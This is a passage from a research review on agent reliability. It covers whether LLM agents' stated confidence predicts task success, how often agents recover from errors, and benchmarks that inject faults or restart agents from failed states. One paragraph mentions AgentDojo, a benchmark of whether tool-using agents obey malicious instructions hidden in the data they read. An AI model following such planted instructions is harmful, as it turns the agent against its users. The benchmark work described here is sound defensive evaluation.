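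In the five steps before the last switch, the rank correlation between confidence and a correct final answer was below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. Hard questions might explain this pattern if they cause both more switches and less informative confidence, so Li and colleagues grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs by how often the model solved each question. The AUROC rose after the last switch in every group, from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

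Difficulty therefore doesn't fully explain the pattern, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching either. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has seen more evidence, so confidence might have become more informative by then even without a switch. A better test would compare steps at the same distance from the end. A monitor also couldn't use the pattern directly, because nobody can know which of eight or nine switches was the last until the run is over.

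The command-line tasks fit the explanation, since agents switched in only half of the runs, about twice per run on average, and halfway confidence was more informative. Li and colleagues suggest that commands create and change files, which commits the agent to its approach in a way that a web search does not. Another possible reason is that a failed command usually returns an error message, so the agent learns early that something is wrong. If the first reason is correct, early confidence is more useful when actions have lasting effects, which is also when early warning matters most. The evidence comes from three models on 89 tasks and covers task failure rather than lasting harm.

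### Retrying after the answer or intervening before it

An agent's stated confidence is an unreliable signal early in a task but a good one late. Li and colleagues compared two existing methods that a harness can use to act on it. The first, AUQ, monitors confidence during the run and makes the agent pause to reflect and replan when confidence drops below 0.8. The second, BrowseConf-Neg, checks confidence only after the agent has answered. If it is below 0.9, the method restarts the task with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten attempts in all.

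For two models on all three research benchmarks, restarting gave higher accuracy than intervening midway when both used a similar total number of steps, including reflection and retries. Accuracy with restarting also kept rising with each extra attempt.

This is good practical evidence for research agents, but weaker evidence about timing, because the methods also differ in the help they give. A restart removes the mistaken context and rules out one wrong answer, while reflection happens within the run that went wrong. Testing timing alone would require triggering the same restart at both points, and measuring an intervention's benefit requires paired runs from the same state. Restarting is also easy here only because searching the web changes nothing that would need to be undone.

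### Calibration that drifts during a run

To measure calibration as well as ranking, Lin and colleagues asked the agent at every step for the probability that its *final* answer would be correct. They call each such step a checkpoint, sort the checkpoints from all runs into ten bins by forecast, and calculate

checkpoint calibration error = Σ over bins (share of checkpoints in the bin × |success rate − mean forecast|)

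The error is 0 whenever the average forecast in each bin matches the success rate, even if the forecasts are wrong at every stage. Suppose 100 early forecasts of 60% come from runs that succeed 80% of the time, and 100 late forecasts of 60% come from runs that succeed 40% of the time. All 200 fall in one bin, where the success rate is 60%, so the error is 0. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap at each step, which is the mean forecast minus the success rate among runs that reach that step. Here the gap is −0.2 early (underconfident) and +0.2 late (overconfident).

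The result was similar when an agent using Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different articles. The agent could take at most six steps for each question.

| Step | Runs still going | Mean forecast | Success rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.490 | 0.657 | −0.166 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.634 | 0.659 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.842 | 0.680 | +0.163 |
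| 4 | 55 | 0.624 | 0.345 | +0.278 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.559 | 0.276 | +0.283 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.453 | 0.133 | +0.320 |

The gap between the agent's forecast and its success rate grows for two reasons. Over the first three steps, most runs were still going and the success rate hardly moved, but the forecast rose from 49% to 84%, so the agent did become too confident. After step 3, the agent detected that it was in trouble and lowered its forecast, but not by enough. The success rate fell further because the remaining runs were mostly the difficult ones.

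The calibration error pooled over all checkpoints was 0.125, which doesn't reflect the error at either the start or the end of the run. Lin and colleagues then applied a standard correction that maps each forecast to the success rate observed for similar forecasts. The pooled error dropped to 0.028, which looks almost perfect, but the gap at step 6 grew to +0.414. A monitor chosen for its low pooled error would therefore give its worst forecasts in the runs most likely to fail.

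A stronger model did not solve the problem. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of the same questions correctly, compared with 66% for Qwen, but it was overconfident at every step, and its pooled error was 0.248, twice Qwen's. Its gap averaged +0.25 at early checkpoints and +0.61 at late ones, though there were only 13 late checkpoints.

### A baseline that knows only the step number

Lin and colleagues also compared the agent's forecasts with a logistic regression that predicts success from the step number alone. The ALFWorld figures come from the household runs described earlier.

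| Task and model | AUROC, agent's forecast | AUROC, step number | Calibration error, agent's forecast | Calibration error, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

On HotpotQA, the differences between the forecast and the step number could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemini's runs were so short and uniform that the step number was useless (0.495), and its forecasts ranked runs significantly better. On ALFWorld, the step number ranked runs much better than the forecasts, because a run still going at step 40 is usually failing. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of task and succeeded 97% of the time, while on the hardest type it averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time.

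The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because these AUROCs pool checkpoints from different steps. At any one step, every run has the same step number, so a monitor at step 20 couldn't use it to decide which runs to stop. The baseline does show that a score can look predictive merely because it changes over time.

Llama's AUROC of 0.29, which is worse than guessing, also needs careful interpretation. Over the last ten steps, its mean forecast exceeded the success rate by 0.83, so the forecast must have averaged at least 83%, up from about 60% over the first ten. The model became more confident while a growing share of the remaining runs were failures. That alone could push a pooled AUROC below 0.5, even if the model ranked the runs correctly at each step. An alarm with a fixed threshold would still do badly, because it would tend to go off early in a run and stay silent later.

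Stated confidence can work on ALFWorld when it is measured at the right moment. Li and colleagues cite a result from the study that introduced AUQ, in which confidence at the final step had an AUROC of 0.913 and average confidence over the run had 0.783. Lin and colleagues used different models, but they also scored every checkpoint in a run, whereas the AUQ study used one score per run.

The agents on ALFWorld also stated their confidence in each action. Over the last ten steps, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in single actions was 0.31 below the share of actions that were right, even though its forecast for the whole task was 0.42 too high. The first figure depends on a lenient definition that counts an action as right if it leaves the agent no further from the goal, so actions that make no progress can also count as right.

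### Methods that combine the steps

Several researchers have built scores that use more of the run than the latest statement of confidence. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give each step's uncertainty Uᵢ a weight Wᵢ and combine all N steps into

U = √( (1/N) Σ (WᵢUᵢ)² )

Each step's uncertainty, Uᵢ, comes from token probabilities. Its weight, Wᵢ, comes from a small statistical model, trained on human-labelled runs, that estimates whether the agent is on track, somewhat off it or far off it. The model's inputs are how closely the run so far relates to the question and how closely each result relates to the action that produced it. If two steps have uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.6 and weights of 1, the overall uncertainty, U, is 0.45. Doubling the second step's weight raises U to 0.86. Combining steps this way avoids multiplying their confidences, which can give the wrong total even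 when each one is calibrated.

SAUP's largest gain was on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.60 for the best method that looks only at the final step. Most of the gain came from the weights, since the same formula without them reached only 0.58. With GPT-4o, the figures were 0.81 and 0.71. But on HotpotQA with GPT-4o, SAUP barely improved on the alternative, with 0.778 compared to 0.772.

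*UProp* (2025) divides uncertainty into an intrinsic part, from the current decision, and an extrinsic part, inherited from earlier decisions. Suppose an agent is unsure which of two people with the same name a question is about and picks one. Each later search may be an obvious choice given that pick, but it still inherits the doubt. UProp estimates the inherited part by sampling alternative decisions and comparing them, and it outperformed the best existing methods in the paper's tests. The sampling takes time, and too few samples can distort the estimate. Lin and colleagues point out a further problem for agents that act on the world, which is that repeating a run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment.

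The third method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, comes from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026). It reduces the token probabilities of a finished run to 48 numbers, which describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within them, what the first and last steps look like, and how long the run was. A logistic regression then turns these numbers into a probability of success. On Humanity's Last Exam, the method had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.66 for stated confidence. In one of those runs, the agent miscalculated the frequency of the last note of a folk song. Its confidence at the last step was 0.97, but the method estimated a 0.05 probability of success.

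The method improved ranking much less. On the same benchmark its AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.63 for the best simpler method, although it reached 0.82 on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. When agents fail most of the time, lowering every score can remove most of the calibration error without identifying which runs fail. The transfer tests suggest that this explains part of the improvement in calibration. When Zhang and colleagues trained the method on a different benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, the AUROC was still 0.645 but the calibration error was 0.50. A version trained on seven benchmarks transferred better. On an eighth, GAIA, which tests general assistants, it had a lower calibration error than a version trained on GAIA itself (0.118 compared with 0.142), but it ranked runs less well (an AUROC of 0.65 compared with 0.69).

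None of this is evidence about early warning. Zhao and colleagues evaluated SAUP on finished answers, and Li and colleagues note that neither SAUP nor UProp measured how predictive power changes during a run. Holistic Trajectory Calibration needs the complete run, including its last step and its length, and length can itself help predict the outcome. On HotpotQA, giving Lin and colleagues' baseline the final length of each run raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65.

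Zhang and colleagues argue for early use by proving that the best possible predictor never gets worse as it sees more of a run, but this would hold even if the predictor learned nothing until the last step. Training their method on partial runs would be easy and would show whether it works early in these tasks. Until someone does that, the method's good results at the end of runs neither contradict the weak early results of Li and colleagues nor show that a better score would also be weak early.

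### Recovery, poor reports or luck

If agents often recover from early mistakes, their early confidence should predict the outcome poorly. Poor prediction doesn't by itself show that agents recover, however, because at least two other explanations fit the same data.

Three agents could each have a halfway confidence with an AUROC of 0.5 for different reasons. The first gets into trouble in half of its runs and reports lower confidence in them, but repairs the damage well enough that they succeed as often as the others. The second never repairs anything. The outcome of each run is already settled at the halfway point, but the confidence it states is a random number. The third makes no mistakes and reports its chances accurately, but whether it finds the right web page in the second half depends on luck. Only the first has shown that it can recover, and a record of confidence and outcomes isn't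 enough to distinguish it from the other two.

Some evidence suggests that poor reports are part of the explanation. Li and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, GLM-5.1's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence, and at 70% the figures were 0.73 and 0.58. The run therefore contained information about its outcome that the agent's confidence did not reflect. The agent's confidence predicted the outcome better only at the end, at 0.93 compared with 0.81. These results cover one pair of models on one benchmark, but they make it unlikely that luck or recovery explains all of the weakness.

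Luck, or something that looks like it, also affects whether an agent succeeds. On BrowseComp questions of medium difficulty, GLM-4.7 succeeded in three to five of its eight attempts, with the same model, tools and question each time. The differences that led to success or failure therefore arose during the run, and some may have arisen after the halfway point.

Path switching alone doesn't show how much of this was recovery, because agents also switch paths when they have made no error. An agent might drop a search because it was built on a misread name, which repairs an error, or drop a sensible search because it found nothing. Counting phrases like "a different approach" includes both cases. To separate them, someone has to read the runs, mark the errors and check what the agent did next.

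## How often agents recover in ordinary runs

Duan and colleagues followed errors in this way to build ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 trajectories in which they found 1,403 errors. Nobody planted the errors or helped the agents. In 986 of the runs, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 worked in browsers and desktop programs. In the other 273, an agent using GPT-5 carried out tasks on websites. The agents repaired 725 of the errors, or 52%, before their runs ended.

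### Labelling an error and its repair

Each error in ReInBench has up to three marked steps. Onset is the step where the error first appears. Recognition is the earliest step where the agent acknowledges the mistake or takes an action clearly aimed at correcting it. Recovery is the earliest step where the recorded state meets a criterion written for that error, such as the departure field holding the right airport. Reaching the same result by another route counts as recovery. Failed attempts at repair count as part of the original error, but an error that comes back after a successful repair counts as a new one. Of the 725 repaired errors, 172 have no recognition step because the agent recovered without visibly diagnosing the error.

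Two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, labelled the runs separately. Software checked the labels for consistency, and a language model reviewed the evidence for them. Three researchers then verified every label by hand without seeing one another's judgments. Where the two models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole run and settled the labels by discussion. The researchers could see the models' labels and explanations, which may have biased their judgments towards the models'. They could also easily have missed an error that both models had overlooked.

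### Quick repairs and lasting errors

Duan and colleagues found that agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks (659 of 1,202) and 32.8% on web tasks (66 of 201). The web agent used a different model and harness, so the gap doesn't show that errors are harder to repair on websites. The web records also lack the original screenshots, so the reviewers may have missed some repairs.

Most repairs were quick. Agents typically noticed an error after about one step, and the median time from the error's onset to recovery was two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. A few repairs took far longer, up to 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on web tasks.

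These medians cover only the errors that agents did repair, so they are a poor guide to how long a monitor should wait. If half of the 659 desktop repairs came within two steps, about 870 errors were still open after that, and the agents went on to repair about 330 of them. An error that has lasted more than two steps therefore has roughly a 38% chance of repair, compared with 55% at the start. (This ignores runs that ended within those two steps.)

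The three desktop models differed in how many errors they made as well as how many they repaired:

| Model | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest recovery rate, but Kimi K2.5 left slightly fewer errors unrepaired because it made fewer to begin with. A recovery rate alone can make an agent look better than it is if the agent makes many trivial errors and fixes them.

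The models also recovered on different tasks. Duan and colleagues found that, of the tasks on which at least one of the three models repaired all its errors, 52.9% were repaired by just one model and only 7.8% by all three. This might mean that a second model could often recover where the first did not, but with one run per model on each task, luck could produce much of the same pattern.

Agents that had already repaired one error in a run went on to repair 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. But an error that an agent has already repaired is probably of a type that is easy for it to repair, so it would tend to repair later errors of that type even if it had learned nothing. A fairer test would compare repair rates for the same type of error with and without an earlier repair.

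### Why partial repair looked no better than none

In the 727 runs that contained errors, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some, and 20.6% when they repaired none.

Repairing only some of a run's errors may do no good, because at least one error remains and one may be enough to spoil the task. Suppose each unrepaired error ruins the task 80% of the time and repaired errors do no harm. A run with one unrepaired error then succeeds 20% of the time, whether the agent repaired five others or none.

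The groups also differ in ways that could hide a benefit of repairing some errors. A partly repaired run must contain at least two errors, so this group probably has more than its share of long or difficult tasks. The group with no repairs includes runs with only one error, which may be minor.

Errors in the same run are often related. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,518 runs from software engineering, command-line work and biology. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. On command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If several errors come from one misunderstanding, an agent can fix some of them without correcting the misunderstanding.

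The 20.6% completion rate without repair suggests that some of the errors didn't matter to the task. Of the fully repaired runs, 40% still failed, perhaps because the agent had run out of steps or could not do the task anyway. Easy tasks make both repair and completion more likely, which alone would produce a gap, so the difference between the 60.0% and 20.6% completion rates is not the effect of repairing errors.

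### Predicting recovery when the error occurs

A monitor could ignore an error if it could predict that the agent was about to fix it. Duan and colleagues built a predictor, ReCoF, for this purpose. It receives the task goal and up to five steps of the run, ending with the error and its immediate result. These steps include the agent's recorded reasoning, its actions and any screenshots.

ReCoF combines several classifiers with a yes-or-no prediction from GLM-5.3-Flash of whether the agent will recover. The classifiers, trained on earlier errors with known outcomes, estimate from the text and images how likely the error is to last. A logistic regression then merges the results, and the weight it gives each classifier depends on GLM-5.3-Flash's prediction. Duan and colleagues trained the classifiers on 559 desktop errors, used 228 more for tuning, and tested ReCoF on 238 errors from unseen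 tasks.

They scored it mainly by Macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of cases a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for repaired and lasting errors. For each model, the best alternative was simply asking GLM-5.3-Flash for a prediction, though another method tied with it on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Agent's model | Macro-F1, ReCoF | Macro-F1, best alternative | Lasting errors missed | Alarms on errors the agent repaired |
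|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 68.8% | 25% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 72.9% | 36% | 28% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.0% | 61.7% | 41% | 29% |

The context of an error therefore helps predict whether the agent will recover, but a monitor using ReCoF would still miss a quarter to two-fifths of the lasting errors. The comparison with simpler methods is also uncertain. The reported rates imply that the test contained only 23 lasting errors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18 for Kimi K2.5. ReCoF's 1.3-point advantage for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is smaller than the variation between repeated fits of the method.

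Real monitoring would be harder because the test supplied the step at which each error occurred, and a live monitor would have to find it. Duan and colleagues also did not carry out any interventions. Predicting that an agent will never repair an error doesn't show that a monitor should step in, because the error may be harmless or impossible to fix.

### First errors in a simulated household

In the ALFWorld runs, Lin and colleagues counted a step as an error if it increased the number of steps the expert planner needed to reach the goal, so nobody had to judge which steps were errors. Qwen3.5-9B made at least one such error in 201 of 512 runs, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 258 of 416.

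| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average position of the first error in the run | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Average stated confidence in that action | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Runs that later got back to the earlier distance from the goal | 60% | 63% |
| Success in runs with an error | 10% | 8% |
| Success in runs without an error | 78% | 71% |

The last row follows from the overall success rates of 51.4% and 31.7%. A monitor that intervened only when confidence fell below 0.8 would have missed a typical first error.

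Lin and colleagues' explanation, that undoing the damage leaves too few steps to finish, surely accounts for some failures but probably doesn't account for all of them. An early error leaves more steps for repair than a late one, so if only the step budget mattered, runs with early errors should succeed more often. Yet only 2.9% of Qwen's runs and 5.6% of Llama's succeeded when the first error came early. Late first errors seemed less damaging, although there were very few of them (18 and 11 runs). An agent that goes wrong early may have a harder task or understand it poorly, and may soon go wrong again. Repeating the runs with a budget of 100 steps would show how many only needed more steps.

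### Coding agents and error messages

Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) gives the company's own count of about 4,000 errors in 1,805 coding runs by eight models. A language model labelled the errors. Snorkel AI has a commercial interest in the subject because it supplies datasets and test environments to AI developers.

Passed runs averaged 2.09 errors and failed runs averaged 2.71. Agents recovered from 95.0% of the errors in passed runs and 73.5% in failed ones. These figures imply about 0.10 unrepaired errors per passed run and 0.72 per failed run, roughly a sevenfold difference. Some of that difference is circular, since an unrepaired error may be the reason a run failed.

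Recovery depended heavily on the type of error. Agents fixed 96% of the errors in which they lacked permission to run a file, usually with one standard command. When the system could not find a server's address, they recovered only 16% of the time (in 38 cases), because the fault was often in infrastructure they could not change. Among the models, Claude Opus 4.5 recovered from 87.0% of its errors and Nemotron 3 Nano from 70.2%.

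Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied how repairs go wrong in 1,794 command-line coding runs by seven models. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and human annotators made the final decisions. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% included a recovery from at least one error. In the 1,184 failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, though the median run lasted 27 steps. The first visible sign of trouble typically came about ten steps after that error.

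In one run, the agent tried to enter a project's folder, but the command failed without any message. The agent assumed it was in the right place and built an entire website in the wrong folder. It received its first error message 21 steps after the mistake, when it tried to save its work to the project.

Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps and unsuccessful ones 12. In 24% of failed runs, the agent mainly kept repairing the wrong problem after its last chance of recovery, and these runs accounted for 39% of all the steps wasted after that point. A monitor might therefore do better to question the agent's diagnosis after several failed repairs than to encourage it to keep trying. But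 Zhao and colleagues only observed the runs, so they could not test whether this would help.

### One question, many recovery rates

Published recovery rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Rahman and colleagues label a step as a mistake only if it changes something, was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. They count a run as recovered only if the agent then solves the task. *ReflectPO* (2026), which introduces a training method for recovery, gives figures for a small model, Qwen3-8B, in conversations that require tool calls. For those figures, GPT-5.6 Terra labeled which steps were wrong and whether the agent later corrected them.

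| Source | Runs | What counted as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI | Coding, passed runs | Error fixed | 95.0% |
| Snorkel AI | Coding, failed runs | Error fixed | 73.5% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Software engineering | Task solved after a first mistake | 72% |
| Duan and colleagues | Desktop | Error fixed | 54.8% |
| Duan and colleagues | Web | Error fixed | 32.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Command line | Task solved after a first mistake | 19% |
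| *ReflectPO* | Tool calls, small model | Wrong step corrected | 18.7% |

In the ALFWorld runs, agents got back to their earlier distance from the goal at least six times as often as they completed the task, so the recovery rate depends heavily on how recovery is defined. Snorkel's count includes mistyped commands, which are easy to fix and which Rahman and colleagues would often not count as mistakes.

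Feedback from the environment probably explains some of the remaining variation. In the software engineering runs, agents failed to catch the first mistake through their own reasoning 76% of the time, yet they solved 72% of the tasks because failing tests exposed the problem. On command-line tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but seldom fixed it. Rahman and colleagues describe these recovery results as directional because they come from smaller samples than their other findings.

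### What newer models leave unrepaired

Most of these rates come from models now several generations old. The web runs in ReInBench date from August 2025, and Zhao and colleagues used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) included newer ones, among them GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3. Its six models attempted 184 long computer tasks, most involving several applications, and human annotators traced the cause of 619 failures.

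Most of these failures began with a misread screen, a bad plan or a decision to stop too early, and only 19% began with a slip in carrying out an action, such as a wrong click. The errors stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became visible only at the final step. Because Hu and colleagues selected failed runs and looked for the error that the agent never undid, their data cannot give a recovery rate for ordinary runs. The three newest commercial and open models accounted for only 137 of the 619 failures, so the totals mainly describe weaker agents. When the agents tried again from their own failed states without hints, none recovered more than 24% of the time.

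GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks, so its remaining failures were probably the difficult ones. This makes it risky to compare recovery rates across generations. Suppose an older agent repairs nine of its ten easy errors and neither of its two hard ones. Its recovery rate is 75%. A newer agent makes only two easy errors and one hard one, and repairs both easy ones. Its rate is only 67%, although it leaves one error unrepaired instead of three.

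### How far hindsight labels can be trusted

Annotators who label the first mistake in a run usually know how the run ended, which can make a harmless step look like a mistake. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested such labels on 47 failed runs by a coding agent. They restored the agent's files and history at many points in each run and let it continue repeatedly to estimate its chance of success at each point. They also asked four language models to mark the first mistake. For 66% of the labels, the agent's chance of success had not fallen at the marked step.

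One of the four was GPT-6.1 Sol, which also labelled errors for ReInBench. It marked a mistake in 8 out of 10 successful runs, while a human annotator did so in only 1 out of 10. Some of the model's labels may refer to real mistakes that the agent repaired. But if a label falls on a harmless step, the agent can "recover" just by carrying on, which inflates the recovery rate. Human checking and a written recovery criterion for each error should reduce this problem in ReInBench but may not remove it, since five of the ten human-labelled steps that Shen and colleagues tested also showed no fall in the chance of success.

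People also agree less about which error was critical in long runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three annotators mark the critical error in each run and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.91 on one set of tool-use tasks and 0.674 on longer runs with more code. The second figure overstates agreement because it leaves out runs on which no two annotators chose the same step.

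An unrepaired error may still have been repairable. If an agent makes a mistake at step 48 of 50, it has two steps to fix it, and the record will show a failure to recover even if three would have been enough. An evaluator can mark the outcome of such cases as unknown. Zhao and colleagues instead left out runs that timed out, which may have removed some of those in which the agent struggled longest. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, includes a state-by-state analysis of 30 runs with tool calls. In nine cases, the wrong action itself made repair impossible, while 14 other errors were still fixable when the run ended. A count of unrepaired errors would combine the two groups, although only better prevention could have helped in the first nine cases.

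Finally, each agent in these records faced its own errors, so even on shared tasks, one agent may have recovered more often than another because its errors were easier to fix. To rule that out, an evaluator has to give both agents the same error.

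## Tests that inject faults or start agents from failed states

An evaluator can give two agents the same error by creating it on purpose, such as by disabling a tool, interrupting a run, or saving the state a failed run left behind and starting other agents from it. Agents that rarely make errors then face as many as agents that often do. If the evaluator also runs the same tasks without the fault, any difference in results beyond chance is the effect of the fault.

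### Continuing from a failed run

Recovery-Bench starts each agent from the state that a weaker agent left after failing a task. Letta, a company that builds long-lived agents, describes how it created the benchmark in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025). Letta first had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, attempt command-line tasks from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench. It kept the failed runs, then gave other models the same tasks, with the files as the failed run had left them and a record of its actions.

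The five models' average success rate fell from 26.3% when they began from a clean start to 11.2% on Recovery-Bench, and their ranking changed. GPT-5 came first on Recovery-Bench despite scoring only 20.2% from a clean start, while Claude 4 Sonnet, which had the highest score from a clean start (34.8%), came third.

That fall may overstate the damage, because tasks that GPT-4o mini failed are probably harder than the average Terminal-Bench task. Suppose GPT-4o mini solves the easiest 10% of tasks, and every other model solves those too. A model that solves 26.3% of all tasks then solves only 18.1% of the remaining ones, even when it starts from the original files. Harder tasks are less likely to explain the new ranking, since they would have to reverse Claude's lead of almost 15 points over GPT-5.

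Letta also varied what the new agent received. The altered files alone reduced success. Adding a summary of the failed run's actions reduced it further, and adding the full list of actions reduced it most. So giving an agent a record of the failed run can make it do worse. Letta has an interest in this result because it develops software that manages what agents keep in their context.

These models all date from 2025. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, from 12 of the benchmark's failed states. They chose the best recovery strategy from one set of runs and measured its success in another. When they chose using one run per strategy, the success rate was 1.4% for Luna, 4.5% for Terra and 8.3% for Sol. These rates are poor evidence about whether the models could repair the tasks, because in 487 of the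 864 runs the model did not follow the test's protocol, so most runs never reached the final check.

### Interrupted runs

A run can also stop when nothing has gone wrong, for example because the user steps in or the context fills up. *ContinuityBench* (2026) measures how such interruptions affect GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on three existing benchmarks. The software stops a run at a chosen point, and an agent then resumes from the live state with either no record of the earlier work, a structured summary, or the summary and the full list of actions. Interruption reduced average success from 41.7% to 28.0%.

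The summary alone did better than the fuller record in 11 of 18 comparisons. If the two were equally good, the summary would do better in at least 11 about 24% of the time, so this is weak evidence that summaries are better, but it does suggest that the full history adds little.

Success rates don't measure how much work an agent needed to finish a task. *Handoff Debt* (2026) points out that a strong coding agent may finish an interrupted task without any notes, but only after working out what its predecessor did. Its experiments therefore vary only the handover notes, keeping both agents, the stopping point and the files the same, and count the extra actions and tokens the second agent uses.

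### Tools that stop working

Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, tested whether agents can find another way to complete a task when a tool fails. They converted database questions into 830 tasks, which an agent solves by searching a library of 4,450 functions and calling the right ones. Each task has at least two solutions that share no functions, one using a single function and another using a chain of several. The software disables the first function the agent tries and returns a message saying that the function is unavailable and the agent should try a different one.

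| Model | Accuracy, all functions working | Accuracy, first choice disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

The models lost 37–45% of their accuracy even though the error message was obvious. They mainly struggled to find the alternative function. In 53–66% of failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When the prompt listed only the three relevant functions, Qwen 2.5 lost little accuracy.

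Some of this loss may be unrelated to recovery, because the second route might be just as hard to find for an agent that had never tried the first. Researchers could measure how much of the loss remains when the first function is removed before the run starts, with no error message. Wang, Hager and colleagues also did not evaluate reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents.

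In *ResiliBench* (2026), Ao, Min and colleagues made tools fail at random, with a base success rate of 80% per call. Retrying is often the right response to such failures. If a task needs four calls and the failures are independent, all four work the first time in 0.8⁴ = 41% of runs. Retrying each failed call once raises that to 0.96⁴ = 85%. Seven models averaged 51.4% with basic instructions, and 62.1% when the prompt included a plan that an algorithm had optimised for unreliable tools.

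Ao and colleagues then put mistakes into the plan, such as steps that were missing or out of order. GPT-4o mini's success fell only from 67.7% to 62.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 60.1% to 20.0%. Unlike a failed call, which returns an error, a mistake in the plan isn't flagged, so the agent has to check whether its instructions are correct.

Sometimes the agent cannot work out what went wrong, however capable the model is. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the server completes the payment, but the server's reply gets lost. The agent sees the same timeout it would see if the payment had never gone through, so it can't tell whether trying again would pay the invoice twice or stopping would leave it unpaid.

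In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) studied such cases by changing only the tool's interface and keeping the model, task and failure the same. Letting agents resume an interrupted call raised recovery from 0% to 100%, as did storing the call's progress where a crash could not erase it. Interfaces that account for a call's effects, for example by making a repeated request harmless, reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points. The gains from 0% to 100% are partly by design, because the study tested each feature on the failure it exists to fix. Even so, a recovery rate can depend as much on the harness as on the model.

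### Damage inside the model

A fault can also affect the model that has to recover from it. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) imitated memory errors by flipping two bits in one randomly chosen model weight and leaving the damage in place for the whole run. More than 4,300 of their 6,814 runs had a fault. Only one of their three benchmarks, AgentDojo, gave agents several turns to recover. It tests whether tool-using agents can complete their tasks without obeying malicious instructions hidden in the data they read.

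| Model | Task completed after a malformed tool call | Task completed after endless repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.4% | 0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 3.3% | 0% |

Some agents noticed that a malformed call had changed nothing and sent a corrected call. Others compared their call with the tool's specification and found the mismatch. The rates are not as poor as they look, because the undamaged Qwen3.6-27B completed only 56% of AgentDojo tasks in one comparison.

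In the other kind of failure, the model repeats a single token until it reaches its output limit. No agent recovered from this, partly because the harness treated a turn without a valid action as a lack of progress and ended the run. A harness that restarted the turn might have saved some of these runs, although the damaged weight would have remained.

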